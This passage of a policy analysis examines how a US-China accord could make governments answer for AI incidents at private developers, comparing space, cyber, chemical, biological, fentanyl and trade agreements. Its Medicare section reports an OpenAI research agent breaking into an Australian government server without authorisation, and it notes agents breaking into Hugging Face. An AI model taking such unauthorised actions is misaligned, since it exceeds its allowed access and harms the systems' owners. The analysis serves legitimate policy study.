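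Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty for harm done through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts of this kind. In 2021 the United States said that it had not found enough state practice to show that due diligence was a general legal obligation. A country that wants warnings about AI accidents would therefore do better to obtain a specific promise than to rely on general law.

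### Promising a result or an effort

Lawyers distinguish between duties of result, such as a builder's promise to finish a house by June, and duties of effort, such as a surgeon's promise to operate with proper care. A surgeon who takes proper care has kept that promise even if the patient dies.

The International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent them. The Court said that a state in this position must use all the means reasonably available to it, but does not have to succeed.

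For AI incidents, the choice of words would decide whether a government had broken its promise when a developer hid something from it.

| Promise | If a developer hides an incident | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| To warn of every serious incident at the country's developers | The government has broken its promise, however careful it was | Governments may refuse to guarantee what companies do |
| To take all reasonable steps to learn of serious incidents and pass on warnings | The government has kept its promise if it had a suitable reporting law and enforced it | The two sides may disagree about what is reasonable |
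| To warn of serious incidents it knows about | The government has kept its promise | A government benefits from not finding out |

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, which is close to a duty of result. Each could accept this because its own forces held the weapons. The wording of the 2026 talks is much weaker because it describes a way to warn without requiring either government to use it. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident.

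If the two governments agree on a legal duty, neither can use gaps in its own law as an excuse for breaching it. The United States remained in breach of its obligations in the *Medellín* case even though its Constitution prevented the president from ordering Texas to comply. American negotiators should therefore avoid a duty of result until Congress has passed a reporting law.

### How the Outer Space Treaty dealt with private operators

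Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with space. In July 1962 NASA launched AT&T's communications satellite Telstar, and in August Congress authorised a private satellite company, later called Comsat. A Soviet draft reserved all space activities "solely and exclusively" for states, according to The Space Review's *The Outer Space Treaty at 50* (2017), while the Americans wanted to let companies take part.

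The two sides compromised by allowing private activity and making governments responsible for it. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The article also requires the "appropriate" state to give private operators "authorization and continuing supervision".

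The main concession came before the treaty negotiations began, when a UN declaration of December 1963 dropped the proposed ban on private operators and made states responsible for them. The Soviet draft of 1966 repeated this provision, while the American draft had no such clause. Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers, write in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet text and asked only to replace "bodies corporate" with "entities".

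Under Article VI, a government cannot escape responsibility by saying that a company acted on its own. Lawyers disagree about whether the company's act becomes the state's act or whether the state is responsible only for making the company follow the treaty. On either reading, the injured country knows which government to complain to and does not need to prove that officials ordered or controlled what the company did.

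Dembling and Arons admitted that "authorization" and "continuing supervision" were open to interpretation, but thought they required at least some licensing and enforcement of government rules. They also thought that strictly private, unregulated activity would break the treaty even if private spaceflight became common. Their example of a supervised company was Comsat, which federal agencies already regulated.

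Licensing has not stopped every violation. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared they were too small to track reliably. The agency later made the company pay $900,000. The United States remained responsible for the satellites, but Swarm had broken a rule and the agency could punish the company for it. No federal agency has comparable authority over a developer that tests a dangerous model without telling anyone.

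The treaty's reporting provisions are also relevant to the incident channel. Soviet negotiators insisted that reports on space activities should generally be voluntary, but they accepted a firm duty to report dangers to astronauts' lives or health. They also opposed a Japanese proposal to route advance notice of potentially harmful experiments through the UN Secretary-General, partly because they thought direct messages would be faster. A secretive government may therefore accept a compulsory warning if it is narrow, protects lives and goes directly to the other side.

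The negotiators left the harder question of compensation for later. Article VII made states "internationally liable" for damage from objects they launched, and India's delegate wanted this to mean liability without proof of fault. Others thought it was too early to decide. In 1972, a separate convention adopted India's position for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight.

### What a similar clause would require for AI

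A version of Article VI for AI would make the US and Chinese governments answerable to each other for the developers in their own countries, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. This would give both governments a strong reason to find out what those developers were doing.

The United States would have to give an agency the power to authorise and supervise frontier developers' work. The MONITOR Act would provide part of this power, but supervision would have to start earlier, to cover testing and internal use, and continue after release, as Article VI requires for satellites after launch.

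China already authorises public AI services through a registration system. Beijing would have to extend that system to internal testing, make developers register important updates, and accept responsibility for incidents that a provincial office failed to pass on.

Both governments would then have to agree on which AI activities are "national". Bessent's idea that each side would warn about its own models depends on such a definition but doesn't provide one. A Californian company can run an agent on servers in Malaysia for a customer in London. Governments have had similar arguments about satellites, but a rocket launch is visible and happens in a known place. One possible rule for AI is that the developer's government answers for training and internal tests, and the government of whoever runs the model answers for its later use. Under that rule, the United States would answer for someone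 in Ohio who downloaded Kimi and used it to attack a bank in Shanghai.

Such a clause could also discourage warnings, because a government that is responsible for every accident at its companies may see each warning as an admission of fault. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents avoided part of this problem by requiring notification without settling who would pay for the damage, and an AI accord could do the same.

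American politics is a bigger obstacle. In 1966 the United States could accept responsibility for private activity in space because there was very little of it and the government already regulated it. Today the Trump administration opposes international rules that would constrain AI, and the companies that build it are some of the most valuable in the country.

### The 2015 cyber accord

The United States and China have already made a promise that covered only what governments do or knowingly support. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to benefit its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on each other's governments. The two governments also agreed to respond to requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from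 their territory, and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

The promise covered private hackers only if officials knowingly supported them. A government would break it by hiring hackers to steal trade secrets for its companies, but not by failing to notice theft by private hackers. A government that knew about the theft and ignored it could argue that tolerance was not support.

The American security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or working in China's interests. In June 2016 it reported that the number of networks they had broken into had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and there are several explanations for the drop.

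- American pressure may have caused it. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to steal for private clients.
- Hackers may have become better at hiding, partly because security companies had exposed their methods.

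The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, so the accord cannot have started it. But FireEye saw the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015, when the two governments were preparing for the summit, so the accord, or the threat of sanctions that led to it, probably helped. Better concealment could explain some of the decline but is a less convincing explanation for all of it, since many groups would have had to improve at about the same time.

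The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was violating the accord. By then much of the hacking had moved from the armed forces to the Ministry of State Security, which widely used contractors. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked for a company in Tianjin and with the ministry's local bureau.

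A later American case shows how contractors make attribution difficult. In March 2025 prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two police officers. They alleged that i-Soon sometimes broke into networks at the request of Chinese security agencies, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies the stolen data. Break-ins that an agency ordered would be acts of the Chinese state, but those i-Soon undertook on its own probably would not be, at least until an agency bought the data. Regular purchases might count as knowing support, but an American diplomat would have to prove they happened. China denies that it sponsors such hacking.

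An AI accord that covered only government conduct could have the same weakness. If it restricted experiments only by armies and ministries, officials could let private developers run those experiments and later deny knowing about them.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

The break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is a real test case for these rules. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server behind a Medicare statistics portal. It read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file.

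The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
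| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Australian public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the report from an inbox for security tips to the prime minister's office. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

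The agent's conduct is not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company that was not exercising public powers, and nothing published suggests that officials ordered the research or later claimed it as their own. Marles said the agent "wasn't asked to" break in, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). If OpenAI did not instruct its own agent to enter the server, it would be very hard to show that the US government did.

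Australia would also struggle with a due diligence claim. It would have to show that Washington knew, or should have known, that OpenAI's agents might do this. That was harder to argue in June, before OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. The intrusion might not have broken international law even if a government had carried it out. Some countries, including France, think that entering a foreign government's computers can violate its sovereignty even without damage, while Britain has taken a narrower view. The damage here was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics.

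In practice, Australia took the matter up with OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned Altman to complain, and his government set up a task force to examine whether the company had broken Australian law. A criminal case could be difficult because Australia's main unauthorised-access offence requires intent, and prosecutors would have to decide whose intent counts when an AI agent chooses the method. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees fundamental gaps in legal liability for AI agents' actions, especially for model developers.

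Political pressure worked faster than the law. OpenAI apologised within a week of the disclosure and promised its own Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Australia could get an answer directly from the company, so it did not need one from the US government.

A clause like Article VI would have made the United States responsible from the first day, although nobody at OpenAI or in the US government appears to have noticed the breach for weeks. If the United States had promised Australia to report only known incidents, it would have had no duty to report this one until OpenAI or someone else told it. A promise to make reasonable efforts would have led to an argument about whether the United States should already have had a law requiring developers to monitor their internal agents.

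### The same breach with a Chinese victim

Suppose the agent had been researching medical spending in China and had entered a statistics server at China's National Healthcare Security Administration. On the same timeline, China's leaders would have learned of the breach on about 19 September, the day before Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York to discuss AI. The news would have become public on the first day of Xi's state visit.

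The legal answer on attribution would be the same, but Beijing would have less reason to believe the facts behind it. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. If Chinese investigators had found the OpenAI agent's intrusion in June, they would probably have suspected the same agency. OpenAI could not have corrected them before August because it did not yet know what its agent had done.

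A mistake about attribution could also lead China to break international law. An injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but only against a state responsible for a wrongful act. If China retaliated against the United States for something that only OpenAI had done, the retaliation could be unlawful even if China had acted in good faith.

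China would also find it harder than Australia to get redress from OpenAI. The company has customers in Australia and reason to keep the Australian government's goodwill, but it does not offer its services in mainland China. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, so a Chinese prosecutor could not expect Washington to hand over OpenAI's staff. Beijing would therefore turn to the US government, which could truthfully say that it had neither ordered the intrusion nor known about it. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt this, because they would have heard similar denials about real intelligence operations.

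The incident channel could help only if someone in Washington decided that the breach was serious enough to report. Before the September summit, Lim and Kok described the proposed system as covering AI incidents that threaten national security. An American official who saw that the agent had read some program files and health statistics could honestly conclude that the breach posed no such threat, but a Chinese official would see an American system running commands on a government server. The reporting threshold would therefore have to account for how an incident looks to the victim as well as how much damage it did.

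China could argue that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, American officials had reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had entered other systems, and they could have passed an early answer to China weeks before the email. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but the United States does not accept that it has a general legal duty of due diligence. China might also hesitate to insist on such a duty, since it could make China responsible for break-ins that companies such as i-Soon carried out on their own initiative.

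## Earlier agreements that had to bind private industry

Governments have often promised one another things that only companies could deliver. This was a small problem for the Outer Space Treaty, because private companies operated very few satellites in 1967. The 2015 cyber accord largely avoided it by covering only what governments did or knowingly supported. Four other efforts, on chemical weapons, biological weapons, fentanyl and trade, required many companies to change their behaviour. Both the United States and China were involved in all four.

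### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also had to cover private industry, because plants that make pesticides, plastics or medicines can often make ingredients for such weapons. Each member must therefore make annual declarations about relevant chemicals and plants, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) explains in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The OPCW also sends inspectors to the plants.

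The treaty lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. A plant's duties depend on which chemicals it handles and in what amounts.

| Type of chemical | Government must declare the plant above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with almost no commercial use | Almost any amount | Almost any amount |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times that amount |
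| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

Companies gather most of the data that governments declare. British declarations draw on information from companies, universities and public bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The government must report past activities within 90 days after the end of each year, and planned activities involving Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins.

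Inspectors then check whether a plant matches its declaration and whether it is making any Schedule 1 chemicals. At plants in the last two categories, they give the host government five days' notice and can stay for only 24 hours unless that government agrees to a longer stay.

Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so the treaty provides for managed access, in which the inspectors and the host country negotiate what the inspectors may see. The plant can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe for a product. In return, the host country must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

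The American chemical industry helped write these rules, according to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later called the industry a "valuable partner" in designing the inspections. Chemical companies had commercial reasons to help. Hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons, and the news in the late 1980s that a West German company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant had embarrassed the whole industry. The treaty also barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it from April 2000. The main American chemical trade association warned the Senate that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join.

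The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass an implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue rules for companies until the end of 1999. OPCW inspectors first visited a private American plant in May 2000. The United States therefore could not carry out the treaty's industrial provisions for its first three years as a member, even though the American chemical industry supported them.

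The American law requires companies to report and keep records, and it allows inspections with the owner's consent or a warrant. A company that refused an inspection originally faced a fine of up to $25,000. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty gives members no such right of refusal, so Congress protected American secrets but somewhat weakened the treaty. American officials would have little ground to object if other countries copied the exception.

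*Bond v. United States*, the main Supreme Court case on this law, concerned a personal dispute, not the chemical industry. Carol Anne Bond had spread chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's mistress, among other places. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, all nine justices ruled against the government in 2014. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault, which states normally prosecute.

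Three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power did not allow the federal government to punish Bond at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The majority avoided that question, the New York Times reported. Its ruling left in place a 1920 decision that a law carrying out a valid treaty is also valid.

A law requiring AI developers to report incidents would have a stronger constitutional basis than the charge against Bond. Congress can regulate interstate commerce with or without a treaty, and companies that sell AI models across the country are clearly engaged in it. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* points out that the government had given up the commerce argument in Bond's case. Congress should state exactly which companies and incidents a law covers, because judges may read a general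 ban more narrowly than the diplomats who negotiated it.

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to OPCW inspection. The organisation planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 25 years, although they visit riskier sites more often. OPCW (2025) found that 68 of the 88 countries that declared relevant plants or activities for 2023 did so on time.

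Governments have committed the best-known violations since 1997. Syria used sarin against its own people after joining the treaty, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. This suggests that the rules for industry have worked fairly well, though occasional inspections could easily miss a careful violator. A member can also demand a surprise "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member country, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

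### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections. In 1995, governments began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. Each country would declare the laboratories and factories most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would visit some of them at random and could investigate suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just spoken in favour of basing an agreement on the draft.

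Drug and biotechnology companies would have had to supply information and admit inspectors. In 1998 their main American trade association, PhRMA, warned that this could expose their trade secrets and damage their reputations, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. The companies had some reason to worry, because the State Department had badly handled a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement. That experience made the industry warier of foreign inspectors.

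But PhRMA opposed only parts of the protocol. Klotz and colleagues, who included industry representatives and arms control advocates, agreed in 2000 on annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about routine visits to plants that were not under suspicion, which the advocates considered essential and the industry considered too risky. The industry also wanted plant managers, rather than government officials, to decide what inspectors could see.

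The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, cited the danger to companies' secrets when he rejected the draft, but he also gave several other reasons. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full text. His strongest argument was that there were too many sites to inspect properly. Making the ingredients of chemical weapons requires special equipment in a limited number of plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands. He expected inspectors to see a nearly random sample of such facilities, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. He also objected to the draft's effects on export controls and on American research into defences against biological weapons.

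At a press conference the same day, Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter, according to USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). An official would probably say this in any case, but Rosenberg, who favoured the protocol, also considered industry a minor factor in *Allergic Reaction*. She accused officials of encouraging companies to complain and then using the complaints to hide other concerns. She pointed out that the draft exempted most drug plants, required no confidential information in declarations and allowed no sampling during routine visits. The United States had reported no trial visits, while other countries had reported 12, all of which concluded that inspectors could do useful work without exposing secrets. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that he was confident of protecting companies' information.

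The US government also had secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and copied a Soviet germ bomb, for research they described as defensive. Random visits could have drawn attention to such projects.

The talks might well have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) recounts that Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, and that Iran would not accept a protocol without changes to export controls. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had an interest in showing that other countries were also to blame. But he documents their demands in detail, and an agreement needed everyone's consent.

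Industry's objections probably did more to weaken the draft than to defeat it. American negotiators insisted on limits that suited both drug companies and the Pentagon, and the administration then complained that the inspections would find nothing. Even if industry had fully supported the draft, nobody would have had a good way to inspect tens of thousands of sites.

After the failure, governments still had only a voluntary annual exchange of information, which began in 1987. In most years since, fewer than half of the convention's members have taken part.

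### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a very strong opioid painkiller that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-related substances as a class, and the controls took effect in May 2019. China had previously banned the drug's variants one at a time, so sellers could change the molecule slightly and sell the new version legally. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that the International Narcotics Control Board had counted 183 variants with no known legitimate use by April 2026, and that laboratories could potentially make thousands.

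The promise depended on Chinese chemical companies, online sellers and shippers, some of which had been profiting from the trade. American inspectors had no right to visit them. The United States could still check part of the promise at its own border by seizing parcels and analysing their contents in laboratories.

The 2019 controls sharply reduced direct shipments from China. In 2016 and 2017, China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officers seized from incoming shipments. In March 2025, the State Department reported that officers had found "almost no" fentanyl coming directly from China since the controls.

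But the trade shifted to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Chinese companies sold them, and criminal groups in Mexico turned them into the drug. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to a peak of 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. Beijing had kept its promise about fentanyl itself, but that promise did not cover precursors.

China also suspended talks on drugs in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed them after Xi met Biden in November 2023. By mid-2025, China had controls on every fentanyl precursor on the international list. In November 2025, it began requiring export licences for 13 chemicals bound for the United States, Mexico and Canada, according to Yates's (2026) testimony to a House committee. It restricted more chemicals around the time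 of Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September 2026.

Recent assessments of these measures differ. The US Drug Enforcement Administration says that some Chinese companies may now be reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico may be struggling to get them. The State Department described Chinese enforcement in 2025 as "uneven and opaque" and complained that Beijing often did nothing about companies selling chemicals that were not yet on its lists. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, found that overall shipment volume had stayed broadly stable since 2020 while the routes, companies and types of chemical had changed. Stable volume is compatible with shortages at illegal laboratories because many of these chemicals also have lawful uses.

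The Chinese government argues that American demand for drugs is the core of the problem and that US tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. But China's Ministry of Public Security said in December 2025 that the two countries had jointly investigated several cases, and a similar statement followed the September 2026 summit.

Deaths from synthetic opioids fell to about 37,400 in 2025, 52 per cent below the peak. China's controls may have helped, but Liu (2026) warned that the evidence does not establish that they did. Wider use of the overdose drug naloxone, better treatment, changes in drug use and conflict among the cartels could all have contributed. Border seizures are much better evidence of whether China kept its 2019 promise, because they measure what Chinese sellers did.

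### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020, Trump and the Chinese vice premier, Liu He, signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion.

Much of this buying was up to companies and families. Chinese airlines had to order aircraft, importers had to choose American soybeans over Brazilian ones, and families had to send their children to American universities. American companies also had to have the goods to sell. Compliance with the purchase targets was easy to check because both countries publish trade statistics. If either side complained, the two had 90 days to settle the dispute. If they failed, the complaining side could take proportionate action.

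China bought $288.8 billion of US exports, 57 per cent of what it had promised, according to Bown's (2022) analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. This was less than China would have bought by continuing at 2017 levels.

| | Share of the promise achieved | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% | Soybeans fell more than 30 per cent short |
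| Manufactured goods | 59% | Carmakers had moved production abroad; Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded |
| Services | 52% | Travel collapsed in the pandemic |
| Energy | 37% | American exporters may have lacked the capacity |

The pandemic is a good explanation for the shortfall in services, since tourism and business travel fell by 90 per cent in 2020, but it is less convincing for goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose by 31 per cent in 2021, so Chinese companies were buying, but not enough from the United States. Leaving out services raises the result only to 60 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). The research service also attributes the shortfall to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy.

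The targets were too high even without a pandemic. Bown called them "completely unrealistic" in Semafor's *Failed 2019 US-Beijing trade deal holds lessons for summit*. American energy companies had reportedly warned the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not supply that much. The trade-war tariffs also stayed largely in place, which gave private Chinese importers a reason to buy elsewhere and may have left more of the buying to state-owned companies.

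Farm products did best partly because Beijing had more influence over the buyers. In *Assessing the 2020 U.S.-China Phase One Agreement*, Arita, Gale and colleagues (2026) put the result for agriculture at roughly 80 per cent and found that higher sales of maize, wheat, soybeans and cotton depended heavily on tariff waivers and state-directed buying. The most durable gains came from changes to Chinese import rules on beef, poultry and nuts, which let private importers buy these products by choice.

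China did better on a smaller promise in 2025, to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by January 2026. In mid-November an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) saw little sign that China would meet the target, and said that state buyers would have to make the purchases for the national reserve. Private importers were still booking Brazilian beans. China did meet it, according to *China buys all 12 million tons of soybeans it promised* (Funk, 2026). Beijing had the power to keep this promise because it could order state buyers to fill its own warehouses, even when private companies had no reason to buy.

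The penalty clause in Phase One had little effect. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline for the purchases. *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that China denies breaking the agreement. The purchase figures show fairly clearly how much China bought, but not how much of the shortfall was its fault.

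### What helped, and whether AI has it

Four cases that differ in so many ways cannot prove which conditions make an agreement work. But they suggest several conditions that help, and frontier AI meets some of them.

Industry support made a large difference to the chemical treaty. Companies helped design inspections they found acceptable, then lobbied the Senate to accept them. They could support the treaty without losing business because it banned something they did not sell. Incident reporting is similar, since no AI developer makes money from models that hack hospitals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already promised to share alerts about serious incidents under the Paris Call. Limits on what developers can build would cost them far more, and they disagree about such limits.

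AI training involves fewer sites to monitor than the chemical industry does. At most a few dozen companies build models near the frontier, in data centres that are hard to hide, whereas the OPCW has to keep track of thousands of plants. Once a developer releases a model's weights, AI is more like biology, because any list of the places where someone could modify the model would be out of date before it was finished. An agreement could therefore realistically cover the developers of frontier models, but not everyone who uses them.

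Governments also need something to measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds for Schedule 3 chemicals are still useful because a tonne of such a chemical is as dangerous today as it was in 1997. Thresholds based on computing power would become outdated much faster. China's class-wide ban on fentanyl suggests defining what an agreement covers by its dangerous properties instead of by name. For AI, that could mean any model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. But testers may need weeks to establish what a model can do and may still miss something, whereas a laboratory can identify fentanyl within minutes.

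Measuring compliance also does not guarantee it. China was visibly falling behind on its Phase One purchases within months, and it still did not catch up.

The chemical treaty's trade ban gave companies in reluctant countries a reason to want their governments to join. Washington has little scope to threaten Beijing with a similar ban because it already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. It could offer to relax those restrictions in return for cooperation, but many in Congress would object. The two governments could more easily pressure other countries by jointly refusing to supply chips to any that sheltered reckless developers. Both would have to resist selling to those countries, though, and Chinese companies currently gain customers by offering open models where American ones are expensive or unavailable.

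Secrets are harder to protect in an AI laboratory than in a chemical plant. Under managed access, a chemical plant can log off its computers and cover its control panels, and inspectors can still take a sample from a pipe. In an AI laboratory, the evidence inspectors need is on the computers. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, while one who learned a chemical recipe would still need a factory. Chinese inspectors would raise a further concern because American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

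Part of managed access could still work for AI. The chemical inspectors' yes-or-no test has an equivalent, in which a developer runs an agreed set of tests on its own machines while inspectors watch and see only the scores. The inspectors would need some assurance that the developer was testing the real model and had not trained it to pass. After a break-in, a developer could show investigators the log of that incident and withhold everything else.

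Before a government's promise can take effect, the government also needs power over the people who have to carry it out. China had that power over its state grain buyers in 2025, but not over every importer in 2020. The United States lacked it over chemical companies for three years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It has no federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so making a binding promise to China now would repeat that mistake. China has more power over its developers, but its experience with fentanyl shows the risk of relying on local enforcement against companies that profit from ignoring violations.

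### Where the comparison fails

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates weapons from products more cleanly than an AI agreement could. A company can stop making nerve agents and still sell pesticides. An AI developer that removes a model's ability to find software flaws may also make it worse at fixing them, which customers pay for. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept limits on capabilities, even with good inspections and protection for their secrets.

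Speed is a more important difference for the incident channel. The chemical treaty requires annual declarations and gives countries three months to complete them, yet a fifth of the countries with something to declare still miss the deadline. Trade statistics take weeks, and the effects of drug controls can take years to appear. None of the four cases required a company to tell its government about an accident overnight so that a foreign government would not mistake it for an attack.

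Nuclear power offers a closer precedent for that. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders. The United States and China both belong to it. Private companies own most American reactors, but the US government can meet this obligation because those companies need a federal licence and must inform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency.

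Other countries can also detect a nuclear accident on their own. Swedish monitoring stations picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, and the wind made its origin fairly clear. The victim of an AI break-in may notice nothing for months, and the traces it then finds may look like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

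## Ways to design an accord when companies build the technology

American law requires the owners of nuclear reactors to report accidents, but no federal law requires the same of AI developers. An accord could address this gap by placing duties on armies, regulators, developers, a public project or the owners of chips.

Two sample promises help compare these designs. In the first, a risk-reduction measure, each government promises to warn the other promptly of any serious incident at a developer in its country. In the second, a form of arms limitation, each promises that nobody in its country will train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power.

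### Covering only what governments own

The easiest accord to keep would cover only nuclear command and military AI, because each president could carry it out by giving orders, without any company's agreement. The two governments have made the most progress in this area. They have had the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported.

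There is a good case for starting with the most dangerous weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race between the two countries would encourage them to automate nuclear decisions and would give leaders less time to think in a crisis. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises to leave humans in charge, because a state falling behind might find automation attractive. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which was meant to allow a retaliatory strike even if the country's leaders were dead.

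A military accord could also cover commercial models that armed forces have installed, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But it would have applied to none of the best-known break-ins of 2026, because private companies were running the models. It could also push risky work out of ministries and into companies, as may have happened with Chinese hacking after the 2015 cyber accord. Supporters can reply that a mistake in nuclear command could kill millions of people, whereas the Medicare break-in exposed some statistics. That is a convincing reason to sign a military accord, but the risks from privately run models would remain.

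The governments could try to narrow the gap by promising to tell each other, on request, whether their own agencies were behind an intrusion. Washington could then assure Beijing that US agencies had not broken into a Shanghai hospital's network, for example, even before Washington had heard from the developer. Intelligence agencies would almost certainly object, because once a government had denied several intrusions, refusing to answer about the next one would suggest that it was responsible.

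### Passing domestic law first

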